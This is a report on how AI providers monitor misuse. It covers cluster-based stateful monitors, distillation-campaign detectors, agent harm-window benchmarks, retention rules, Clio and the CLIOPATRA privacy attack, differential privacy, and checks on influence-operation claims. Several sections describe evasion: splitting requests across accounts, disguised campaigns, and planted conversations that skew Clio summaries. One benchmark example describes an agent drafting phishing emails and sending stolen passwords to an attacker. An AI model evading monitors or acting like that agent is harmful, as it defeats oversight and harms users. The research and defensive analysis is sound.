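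Their monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. **Score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of similar requests, whoever sent them. The request joins the nearest cluster, whose centre shifts slightly to reflect it. If no cluster is close enough, the request starts a new one.
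4. **Escalate.** A second language model steps in if the request is suspicious in itself, or if its cluster has gathered enough evidence. This model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

The third step makes the system fast because there are far fewer cluster centres to check than past conversations. Comparing a request with every conversation would take longer as the records grew.

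In the fourth step, the system adds up the highest scores in the cluster and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose it adds the top five and escalates at 2.0, while the ordinary monitor refuses only requests that score above 0.8. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, would all get past the ordinary monitor, but their sum of 2.25 would trigger escalation. The system removes duplicates first, so that one user who repeats a question cannot fill a cluster.

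Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among records of innocent coding and web-browsing sessions. With ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81 to 87% of the attacks while refusing 2.4 to 3.1% of innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate of wrongful refusals. With a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 66% of the attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, while each refused about 1.5% of innocent conversations.

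The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison of the slowest detections, attackers took 25 harmful steps before the stateful monitor stopped them and 37 before the ordinary one did. In those extra steps, an attacker who was still looking for a way into a network can get in and leave with the data. About 99% of requests were barely delayed, because the system rarely needs the second language model.

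These gains are real, but they come from easier conditions than a provider faces. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows very large. Their hardest mixture had a hundred innocent conversations per harmful one, whereas the worked example has 100,000 innocent accounts per adversary. Even at a hundred to one, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals among 27,200 innocent conversations, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations in the same stream.

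Another limit is that the traffic was simulated. The innocent sessions came largely from public collections of software tasks, which are probably more uniform than what millions of customers type. The attacks were exercises from hacking contests. The researchers told the monitor to treat these as forbidden, though a real provider might well allow them. Results on a provider's own logs could be better or worse.

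To test the monitor, the researchers had six people spend two months attacking successive versions of it with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to weaken it, some of which led to repairs. They also learned that it caught people trying to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. These people tend to reuse variants of the same trick, even from new accounts, so their attempts end up in the same cluster.

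One weakness was that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false positives among innocent users who arrived later. Brown and colleagues reduced the problem, but some of it is inherent in the method, which examines a person more closely because of what strangers have written.

### Ordinary users who act alike

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reached a less hopeful result. Khilar used a public collection of real users' ChatGPT conversations as the background, treated each hashed internet address as an account, and added simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts each. Khilar developed detectors on one period to find groups of accounts whose questions changed together, then fixed the detectors' design and tested them on 17 later weeks.

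The detectors caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100% of those weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none during development. When Khilar disguised the campaigns, the best detector still caught them in 50 to 96% of weeks, depending on the test, and the other two caught none.

The main obstacle was that innocent users also act alike. Many students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A hostile group stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week. During development, Khilar simulated honest teams testing a model on a standard set of maths problems, and the teams triggered the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the distillers did.

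The other obstacle was that hostile accounts are rare. In most of the tests, they made up 14 to 50% of the accounts observed. When their share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms near the intended rate. In the worked example, adversaries make up only 0.001% of accounts. A provider could first narrow the search, for instance to new accounts that pay in the same way, but then much of the detection would come from the payment records.

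Khilar's most promising result comes from combining the two kinds of evidence. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96 to 100% of the full set, but it relied on a threshold and a campaign size that a real investigator would not know. This suggests that comparing what people write is more useful for extending a case than for starting one. An investigator who has found some accounts through a tip or a payment card can look for others that behave the same way.

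The findings may not apply to every kind of adversary. Unlike distillers and propagandists, a spy asking for help with one report does not send many similar requests. Text alone also cannot always separate a hostile group from ordinary users. Some distillers pass on requests from real customers, and Khilar argues that if distillers' traffic matches that of ordinary users, no monitor that sees only the questions can tell the two apart.

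### When monitors notice harm

A monitor can correctly flag a harmful conversation but do so at the wrong moment. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this at Oxford on about 6,200 synthetic conversations between a user, an AI agent and the agent's tools. An agent here is a model that acts over many steps, such as searching the web or sending emails. In the harmful conversations, they marked a "harm window" from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal.

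In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the conversation at message 1 interrupts someone who has not yet done anything wrong, but if the first flag comes at message 71, the attacker already has the data.

When allowed to flag up to 10% of innocent conversations, most monitors caught 78 to 96% of the harmful projects that users had split into parts. But their first flag fell within the harm window in only 14 to 50% of cases, and nearly all the rest were early. The researchers inspected 21 early flags, which often concerned preparatory steps. In one case, the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful.

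Pramod and colleagues also tested monitors on conversations in which the model refused the first harmful request. Most of the monitors flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as errors because the model did no harm, and they warn that real users could face interruption or human review over requests the model would have declined anyway.

Investigators can learn from requests that a model refuses. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the request was the best evidence OpenAI had of what the operators intended. An early flag can also help someone warn a target, even if it would be a poor reason to block the user. A provider may therefore need a strict threshold for interrupting a conversation and a looser one for gathering leads. The looser threshold exposes more innocent people to scrutiny, and they would have no way of knowing.

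These results are more useful for comparing monitors than for forecasting. One AI model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and other models marked where the harm began. Two models that marked the same 40 conversations chose the same message in 67.5% of them. The 10% allowance for false flags is also very generous, since it would permit 10 million of them among 100 million accounts.

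### What the provider has to keep

Better detection requires more user data, linked and kept for longer. After a single-session check, the conversation can be discarded. Magnet requires a record for each user, and Brown and colleagues' monitor requires a shared store of suspicious requests from all users. Isak and Dressman suggest that detectors could next link accounts by payment method, device and internet address, which would tie what people write even more closely to their identities.

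The methods differ in how long they need the conversation text. Khilar compares each week's questions with those of the previous four weeks, and sets the alarm threshold from at least eight earlier weeks. Anthropic requires 30 days' storage for its most capable models, slightly less than the five weeks needed for the comparison. For the older weeks, though, a provider could keep the scores and delete the conversations. Magnet's checklist needs no text once the model has read a session, but the marks never expire, so a user who asked for a login page in January would still have that mark on file in December.

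Pooling has its own risks. Khilar warns that outsiders can indirectly learn about other people's questions through a statistic based on everyone's questions. A store of a service's most suspicious requests would also tempt thieves.

A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping long records only for accounts that already look suspicious. This would spare most users and work against adversaries who reveal themselves early, but not against those who split up their work, because the early parts look harmless. As Isak and Dressman argue, nobody can tell in advance which harmless-looking piece will matter, and the provider may have deleted it by the time a later request makes it significant.

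## Limiting who reads conversations and for what purpose

The longer a provider keeps conversations, the more it matters who can open them. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to search users' chats for misuse, but they tell business customers much more than they tell consumers about who reads them.

### What the companies promise

The 24 August version of OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives the company the same broad right to monitor content as its US policy. It does not specify which employees may read a chat or what must happen before they do. OpenAI also uses outside contractors to help review flagged content, and says they keep samples only during the review.

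Anthropic is more specific about its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags something, and a log they cannot alter records each access. But Anthropic wrote these rules for organisations that previously had zero data retention, and they do not cover consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a related feature that notifies business customers each time a reviewer views their content.

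Both companies remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, but the exceptions cover much of what an investigator would want. The periods for Anthropic come from two undated help pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chat that a consumer deletes | Up to 30 days, longer for safety or legal reasons | Up to 30 days, longer for safety or legal reasons |
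| Content that breaks the rules | No fixed limit for content or accounts it has banned | Up to 2 years if automated systems flag it |
| Classifier's score for that content | No separate period | Up to 7 years |
| Ordinary API traffic | Up to 30 days, longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 30 days, longer to enforce its usage policy |

Suppose that in January 2027 one of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses. Anthropic could keep the text until January 2029 and the classifier's score until January 2034. For the last five years, nobody could check the score against what the nurse had written.

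Business customers are exempt from the consumer privacy policies but not from monitoring. Anthropic says the two-year and seven-year periods also apply to their flagged chats. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models from a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It has to notify the customer in writing first. The notice is useful to a bank whose login somebody has stolen, but it would also warn a customer who is the adversary.

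### Whether threat intelligence fits the stated purpose

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with personal data, even data it collected lawfully. Its *purpose limitation* rule requires the company to state specific purposes at the start and bars later uses incompatible with them. Its *data minimisation* rule allows the company to use only the data it needs for those purposes.

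OpenAI's stated purpose of preventing misuse clearly covers finding and closing a hostile account, and it also covers reading further to find the same person's other accounts. It is less clear whether it covers reading months of status reports to learn how a foreign police force organises its staff. OpenAI could argue that such reading protects the people the police are harassing, since its policy separately lists protecting the rights and safety of third parties.

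"Preventing misuse" fits least well as a purpose when the intelligence also serves the company's own interests, as with OpenAI's report on the Chinese campaigns against data centres and OpenAI itself. The company had good reason to stop covert accounts from misusing ChatGPT, but few users would expect that purpose to include studying the company's critics. A provider could reduce the risk of self-interested investigations by having someone outside its policy and communications teams decide which accounts to investigate.

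Broad wording in a privacy policy does not settle whether a provider may read chats for threat intelligence. Versions of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* have listed detecting and preventing violations of its terms, including fraud and abuse, among the company's legitimate interests. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. A provider would have a stronger case if it told users plainly that staff may read flagged chats to investigate spies, scammers and propagandists, and may share the findings.

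The "legitimate interests" legal basis also requires a balancing test, in which the user's interests must not outweigh the company's. The user can object, and the company must then stop processing the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. It would have such grounds against a hacker with a list of embassies to attack, but probably not against a crime novelist whose vocabulary had triggered a classifier.

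Data minimisation restricts investigators more in practice. If three messages show that the novelist is harmless, the provider has no good reason to open the whole account. The same principle applies to how long providers keep data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic has argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" but has not shown that this period must be 30 days.

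Business traffic raises a further problem because EU law distinguishes a *controller*, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. AI companies usually act as processors for their business customers. In its standard data agreement, OpenAI (2024) agreed to use customers' data only to provide and support its services, which included monitoring for abuse. That covers blocking a hostile API customer. Writing a public report about the customer is harder to describe as work done on the customer's behalf, and a processor that sets its own purposes becomes a controller with its own duties. Oddly, under such an agreement the Cambodian romance scammers, who used OpenAI's API, would have been the controllers of their victims' data.

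### How Clio summarises conversations

A provider can learn a good deal about misuse before any person reads a chat. Anthropic's tool Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, has AI models read conversations and shows analysts only descriptions of groups of them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). If a man who works at a bakery with 15 employees asks Claude how to tell his boss that he has epilepsy, analysts see at most a description of the group that includes his conversation.

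1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants done. The answers are called *facets*. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so this facet might be "get advice on telling an employer about a medical condition".
2. Another model turns each facet into an embedding, and Clio sorts the embeddings into clusters with a standard method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres, assigns each facet to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
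3. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. If only a handful of people had asked about epilepsy at work, their cluster would disappear.
4. A model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster and writes a short title and description, again without private details.
5. A final model checks each description and removes clusters that still contain private information. This includes anything that could identify a small organisation, such as the bakery.

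Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it leaves out steps 3 and 5 of the procedure, so a cluster can describe a single account, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated reviewers read its conversations, and Anthropic does not ban anyone based on the cluster alone. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the reviewers found that the accounts were working together and removed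 them.

Anthropic's description of Clio as privacy-preserving therefore applies mainly to its use in research. The safety version still reduces how much staff read, because they can dismiss an innocent cluster from its description. It also helps Anthropic correct its classifiers' errors, which spares some people a review. Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of Dungeons & Dragons monsters' combat statistics.

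The two uses are partly connected. When Anthropic finds violations of its rules in research runs, it passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The results do not name accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to search for.

### The attack on Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from the research version of Clio. They ran their own copy on synthetic medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat, a public collection. The attacker added conversations designed to make Clio reveal what a particular person had discussed, then read the resulting summaries. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, the attacker recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack often produced no answer, but nearly 100% of the answers it did produce were correct.

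With 100,000 chats in the pool, the precision did not drop, but fewer people were vulnerable. The researchers also found that the AI audit, the last of Clio's protections, missed major leaks.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. The company responded promptly, commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters for sensitive details and tighter restrictions on access to Clio.

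In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pilot in which three outside research groups had used the tool. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and staff checked every cluster description before releasing it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the company also gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

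Anthropic considered planted conversations possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know a study's dates or research question, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit does not rule out their attack, because outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and publishing the clusters gives attackers a reason to try. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than currently seems practical.

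Both positions have some support. The distillation campaigns against Claude showed that an attacker can send it a great many conversations. But the experiment always included the target's chat in the data Clio analysed. If a study drew 250,000 conversations at random from 500 million, any one chat would have a one in 2,000 chance of inclusion. The 65% figure therefore shows how weak Clio's filters can be once a chat is in the sample, not the overall risk to an ordinary Claude user.

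The attack also matters for investigations, because if text inside a chat can influence Clio's summaries, an adversary might be able to make a hostile conversation look unremarkable. Nobody has shown this against Anthropic's safety runs, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries' actions could keep Clio from detecting harmful behaviour.

Simple protections help against careless summaries. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted secret strings, such as invented email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the summaries quoted the chats, they leaked a secret in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Dropping clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and deleting text that looked like contact details or a planted string reduced the leaks to zero. The test was favourable because the filter was written to match the kinds of secrets planted. The size limit also removed 41%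 of the clusters, and a small group of adversaries would be most likely to appear in those.

### What a formal guarantee would add

Clio depends on several imperfect filters not all failing at once. *Differential privacy* instead sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect what an analysis releases. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's conversations. An analysis M, which contains some deliberate randomness, is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

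Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether that person was in the data.

For a simple count, an analyst can achieve this by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the count will usually be off by about two, which makes no practical difference if 40,000 people asked for help with their CVs. The guarantee also holds whatever else is in the dataset, including conversations an attacker has planted, which is why Annamalai and colleagues consider formal protection necessary. They name one system, Urania, that offers it. Tamkin and colleagues say formal protection is difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces detailed text instead of counts.

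The same guarantee would hide a lone spy. Suppose an investigator wants an alarm that goes off 90% of the time when one particular spy is using the service, and so stays silent 10% of the time. With ε at 0.5, it can stay silent at most e^0.5 × 10%, or about 16.5%, of the time when the spy is absent, so it would give a false alarm at least 83.5% of the time. Raising ε to 3 would allow a false-alarm rate as low as 4.5%, but one person's presence could then make some results 20 times more likely, whether that person was a spy or an innocent user.

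Differential privacy requires results to look nearly the same with or without any one person, so no algorithm that satisfies it can reliably single out one user. If it protects each account separately, it can still reveal a campaign with thousands of accounts, which would stand out despite the noise added to the results. It therefore protects published statistics well and could help find mass abuse, but an investigator looking for one consultant who is building a surveillance platform needs access to individual records.

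### People who never agreed to anything

Restrictions on reading users' chats do not fully protect other people whose details appear in the chats, such as the dissidents in the Chinese status reports or the victims of the Cambodian scammers. When Russian-speaking hackers used Claude to study stolen drone designs, Anthropic may also have received a company's confidential material.

These people did not accept the provider's terms, and most cannot know that it holds their data. Anthropic acknowledges that it may incidentally process data about non-users and that they may have privacy rights. But a dissident in Berlin who doesn't know that a Chinese police report exists is unlikely to ask an American AI company for a copy.

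Where EU law applies, a company that gets someone's data from another source must normally inform that person, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort or seriously undermine the purpose of using the data. The law also gives extra protection to data about political opinions, religion, ethnicity and health, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough to justify using such data. One exception is for information that people have clearly made public themselves, which might include a dissident's posts on X but not a police officer's notes on the dissident's family.

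The strongest reason for a provider to read about victims is to help them, which also suggests a limit on what it should read. An investigator may need a dissident's name to check whether fake accounts are impersonating that person. Opening the dissident's own ChatGPT account to find out whether the police were right about them is unnecessary and would extend the surveillance the investigation was supposed to expose.

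A provider should also avoid building a permanent list of victims. A stolen file naming every critic a police force has targeted would be valuable to that police force. Investigators can replace names with codes in their working notes and keep the key separately for the few people who need it to send warnings. The provider may have to keep a sample of stolen designs or customer records as evidence, but once it has warned the owner, it has little reason to keep the rest for two years.

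### Services the provider cannot read

A provider could avoid many of these problems by making itself unable to read prompts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards partly do this for businesses. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, points out that a company's systems may still have access to data that its employees can't see. Software must decrypt a prompt to scan it, wherever the prompt is stored. When the article appeared in August 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

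Stronger designs rely on hardware. With *confidential computing*, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot inspect it. With *remote attestation*, the hardware provides signed evidence of which program is running, which a customer can check before sending anything. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads an OpenAI team working on such systems, argued in a 2026 talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that they can support strong safety checks without making human access routine. He also named remaining problems, including appeals, security incidents and software updates. An update could change what the protected program reveals.

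Sealing protects users from thieves and court orders as well as curious employees, because the company has no readable chats to steal or hand over. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention. Sealing may also make people who need confidential advice, including dissidents, more willing to ask for it. The same design could protect both dissidents and the police officers who harass them.

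But a sealed service would have kept OpenAI from learning most of what it knows about the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. A classifier inside the sealed system might have reported an influence operation, but OpenAI's staff would not have seen the dissidents' names or the hashtag that led them to the posts. Human readers also correct mistakes, but when a sealed system wrongly blocks someone, the provider cannot see the conversation unless the user agrees to show it.

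The case for sealing is strongest where someone other than the provider can investigate, such as a bank's security staff, who can read an alert and decide what to do. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic's business customers objected to who would do the reviewing, not to review itself. With an anonymous consumer account, the only person besides the provider who can read the alert is the suspect. This is a good reason to seal business services first, but doing so leaves the bakery worker with less privacy at home than a bank employee has at work. Providers that keep consumer chats readable should therefore put strict limits on their own staff.

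### A ladder of access

Investigators could start with as little information as possible and justify each request to see more. Anthropic already has parts of such a system in Clio, its approved reviewers and its access logs. A full version could have three levels.

| Level | What the investigator sees | Who approves | What the log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Descriptions and sizes of clusters above a minimum size | Standing permission for trained analysts | Each search and its purpose |
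| Pseudonymous excerpt | Flagged messages and a few around them, with codes for names and accounts | A senior investigator | The alert, the messages opened and the decision |
| Full account | Conversation history, files, identity, payment and connection records | Someone outside the investigation team, such as a privacy lawyer | The reason, the scope, an expiry date and every item opened |

An investigator can skip the first level. A lone spy will not appear in any large cluster, so a classifier's alert or an outside tip may lead the investigator straight to an excerpt. Clio's safety runs also belong at the second level, because their results can describe a single account and staff can trace them to it.

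The middle level would spare the largest number of innocent people. In the earlier example, 500 innocent accounts were left after two rounds of automated checks. If reviewers could clear nine in ten of them from excerpts, investigators would open only 50 innocent accounts in full. But the excerpts have to be long enough to show context, or reviewers will ask for the full account whenever they are unsure.

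Replacing names with codes does not always hide people's identities. A plan to discredit a Japanese politician who has criticised China's record in Inner Mongolia points to Takaichi even if the software calls her "Politician A". The investigator would also soon need her real name to search for the campaign online, and could then request access to the full account, limited to certain dates and files. Using the account's payment card to find a second account should require a new approval, since the card may be stolen and the second account may belong to the card's rightful owner.

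Some cases are too urgent to wait for a lawyer's approval. If a message suggests that someone is about to be killed, an investigator should be able to open the account immediately and have an independent reviewer check the decision the next day. The provider should count how often investigators use this exception, because a team that uses it every week has in effect dropped the approval step.

A log deters misuse only if someone reads it. Business customers who use Access Transparency can check Anthropic's log themselves, but showing the log to a consumer under investigation would reveal the investigation. An outside auditor could instead check a random sample of consumer cases, including those in which the investigator found nothing.

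## Checking whether an adversary's account of itself is true

An investigator who is allowed to read the contents of an account still has only the user's word for much of what they say. In the operation OpenAI named "Dark Clark", Russian operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operatives' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value".

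### Five ways an upload can mislead

Staff want their superiors to think well of them, so the most obvious problem is boasting. A boastful report usually describes something real but inflates the numbers or the credit. If the same user edits both a daily tally and a monthly summary, the tally is the better evidence. Admissions of failure are also more believable than claims of success, because nobody would invent a failure to impress a boss. For example, OpenAI found that some romance scammers had pasted in conversations that ended with the target calling them out.

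A novelist or someone playing a spy game can also write a convincing status report, and can change 30 agents to 300 without having to find desks for the other 270. Requests for help with such practical problems are better evidence that an operation is real, because a real manager has to solve them. For example, a scam centre that OpenAI thought was "highly likely" to be in Myanmar had ChatGPT assign desks and dormitory places, and some of its workers asked about the penalties for online fraud. A thorough novelist might make one such request, but probably wouldn't keep making them for months.

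Journalists and security analysts may paste in a scammer's script or a leaked police document for research. They mostly ask what the text means or who might have written it, while an operator asks how to improve it or what to do next. Both may ask for a translation, so an investigator sometimes has to look at the user's other work to tell them apart.

Some users submit a report that somebody else wrote. An investigator can search for an earlier copy and check whether the user knows things the document leaves out. The "Dark Clark" operatives discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), OpenAI concluded from this that they probably controlled the think tank and were not just employees or observers.

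Planted material is the hardest to detect. An adversary who expects the provider to read its uploads could submit false reports to incriminate a rival or to make a small operation look formidable. A careful forger would include failures and dormitory lists too, so the upload alone cannot rule out forgery. The investigator needs evidence that the forger could not easily have arranged, such as another company's login records or a victim's copy of a message. Faking a year of office work to fool one company would take a lot of work, so a single dramatic document from a new account is more suspect than a long, dull history.

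### The takings of "Date Bait"

OpenAI called the Cambodian romance scam "Date Bait". The scammers bought social media ads for a fake dating service, Klub Romantis, and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where staff charged them rising sums for "tasks" and finally invented one large fee, which the scammers called the "kill". The scammers' inputs suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify, and that they had hundreds of targets at a time.

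The number of targets is easier to check than the money. The scammers ran part of their chat through OpenAI's API, so the company could in principle count separate conversations in its own logs. The count would be rough because one man might start several chats. But victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet, so only the banks and payment companies could see whether the money arrived.

The scammers' daily reports gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take at the end. Adding these up would give the total the gang hoped to take rather than its actual income. The gang also tracked the performance of its departments, which gave staff a reason to exaggerate. The number of targets doesn't indicate the number of victims either, because some targets recognise the scam and pay nothing.

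OpenAI's own account is not entirely consistent. It first describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but its section on impact mentions only hundreds of targets and adds that OpenAI could not verify the claims. One currency conversion also looks wrong. A caption converts a demand for 20.5 million rupiah to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it would be about $1,200.

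Outside evidence was better for "False Witness", a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one real firm that the scammers impersonated had issued public warnings. These warnings confirm that the scheme existed, but they don't confirm the losses of thousands of dollars that the scammers' messages suggested.

### Claims made to superiors

Investigators could compare some of the "Dark Clark" operatives' claims with news reports. In March 2026, the fact-checkers at Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. CyberScoop reports that in May the group released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

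Fact-checks and denials are good evidence that a story spread, because officials rarely deny something nobody has heard, but they are poor evidence of who made it up. Lupa Media could have debunked a local prankster's video in the same way. OpenAI's own records are better evidence of authorship. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, as Antoniuk reported. A script a user drafts before the recording appears connects that user to the fake much more firmly than a later boast. But in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign material with its models.

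The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Peru, posing as Lima's regional education authority. In the email, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Huo found a Peruvian news report of one such event. A Polish article about it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

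These articles are evidence that the event happened and that a politician reacted. They are weaker evidence that the fake email caused the event, and these operators were known to take credit for other people's work. The school's copy of the email would help settle whether it did.

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", was easier to check because its main products were public. The operators invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish their articles and pitches to editors, and wrote internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes a column by one of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", in a small Florida newspaper. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in Middle East Monitor, according to Huo. In its *MEMO statement on articles removed following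 OpenAI’s report* (2026), the outlet acknowledged removing articles but called the influence operation "alleged".

The articles' reach is harder to determine. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the stories often drew few comments or reactions. Posts under the Hoskins name also appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, but anyone can publish there without review, so those posts do not show that the operation fooled an editor.

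### What one match can prove

Bayes' rule shows how much a match between a report and the outside world should change an investigator's mind:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the claim is true ÷ chance of a match if it is false).

Suppose a user's report names a rare hashtag, as the report on the campaign against Sanae Takaichi did. The investigator starts with even odds that the operation is real. If it is, there is a 60% chance of finding the hashtag online, since social networks may already have deleted the posts. If the user made everything up, there is a 0.1% chance that the same phrase turns up by accident. The investigator finds it, and the odds become

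1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.001) = 600 to 1,

or a probability of about 99.8%. Even a sceptic who started at 100 to 1 against would end at 6 to 1 in favour. A failed search would matter much less, lowering the probability from 50% to about 29%.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure. If the investigator searches for 50 phrases, each with a 0.1% chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Finding one match would then give odds of at most about 20 to 1. Investigators should therefore record every phrase they searched for, including the ones they didn't find.

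The calculation also compares only a real operation with an invented one. Someone who had seen the hashtag on X could have put it in a report without taking part in the operation. If the investigator thought, before finding the match, that the user was four times as likely to be a participant as an observer, the odds would remain 4 to 1 afterward, because both would know the hashtag.

Timing can distinguish a participant from an observer. Suppose a participant has a 50% chance of describing the campaign's themes before the first post appears, and an observer has a 1% chance of guessing them. An early description then raises the odds that the user is a participant from 4:1 to 200:1. The early request for help with the Takaichi campaign was evidence of this kind.

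None of this strongly supports the user's claim that 300 people worked on influence operations in the province, since thirty people could have posted the same hashtag. Payroll records would be much better evidence. The match makes the user somewhat more credible, but an official can describe a real campaign accurately and still exaggerate the size of the staff.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the impact of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020, before Nimmo joined OpenAI. Its six categories measure how far an operation's material spreads beyond the accounts that posted it. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* reported a rating in the lowest category, and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported a rating at the low end of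 the third category.

| Category | How far the material spreads | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese campaign about American data centres |
| 2 | Several platforms without reaching real communities, or several communities on one platform | Social media comments in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some signs of a genuine audience | International Burke Institute |
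| 4 | Beyond social media, into established media outlets | Articles in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians, repeat or respond to it | "Dark Clark" |
| 6 | It leads to a policy change, violence or other concrete action | None by October 2026 |

The scale is useful because it relies on events that outsiders can often check, but one event can change a rating considerably. "Dark Clark" was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category 5, and Huo says it ranks as the widest-reaching so far because a political figure responded to it publicly.

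Ratings can also be wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. Researchers, including the French government agency VIGINUM, later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add their material without the websites' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) lowered the rating to Category 2.

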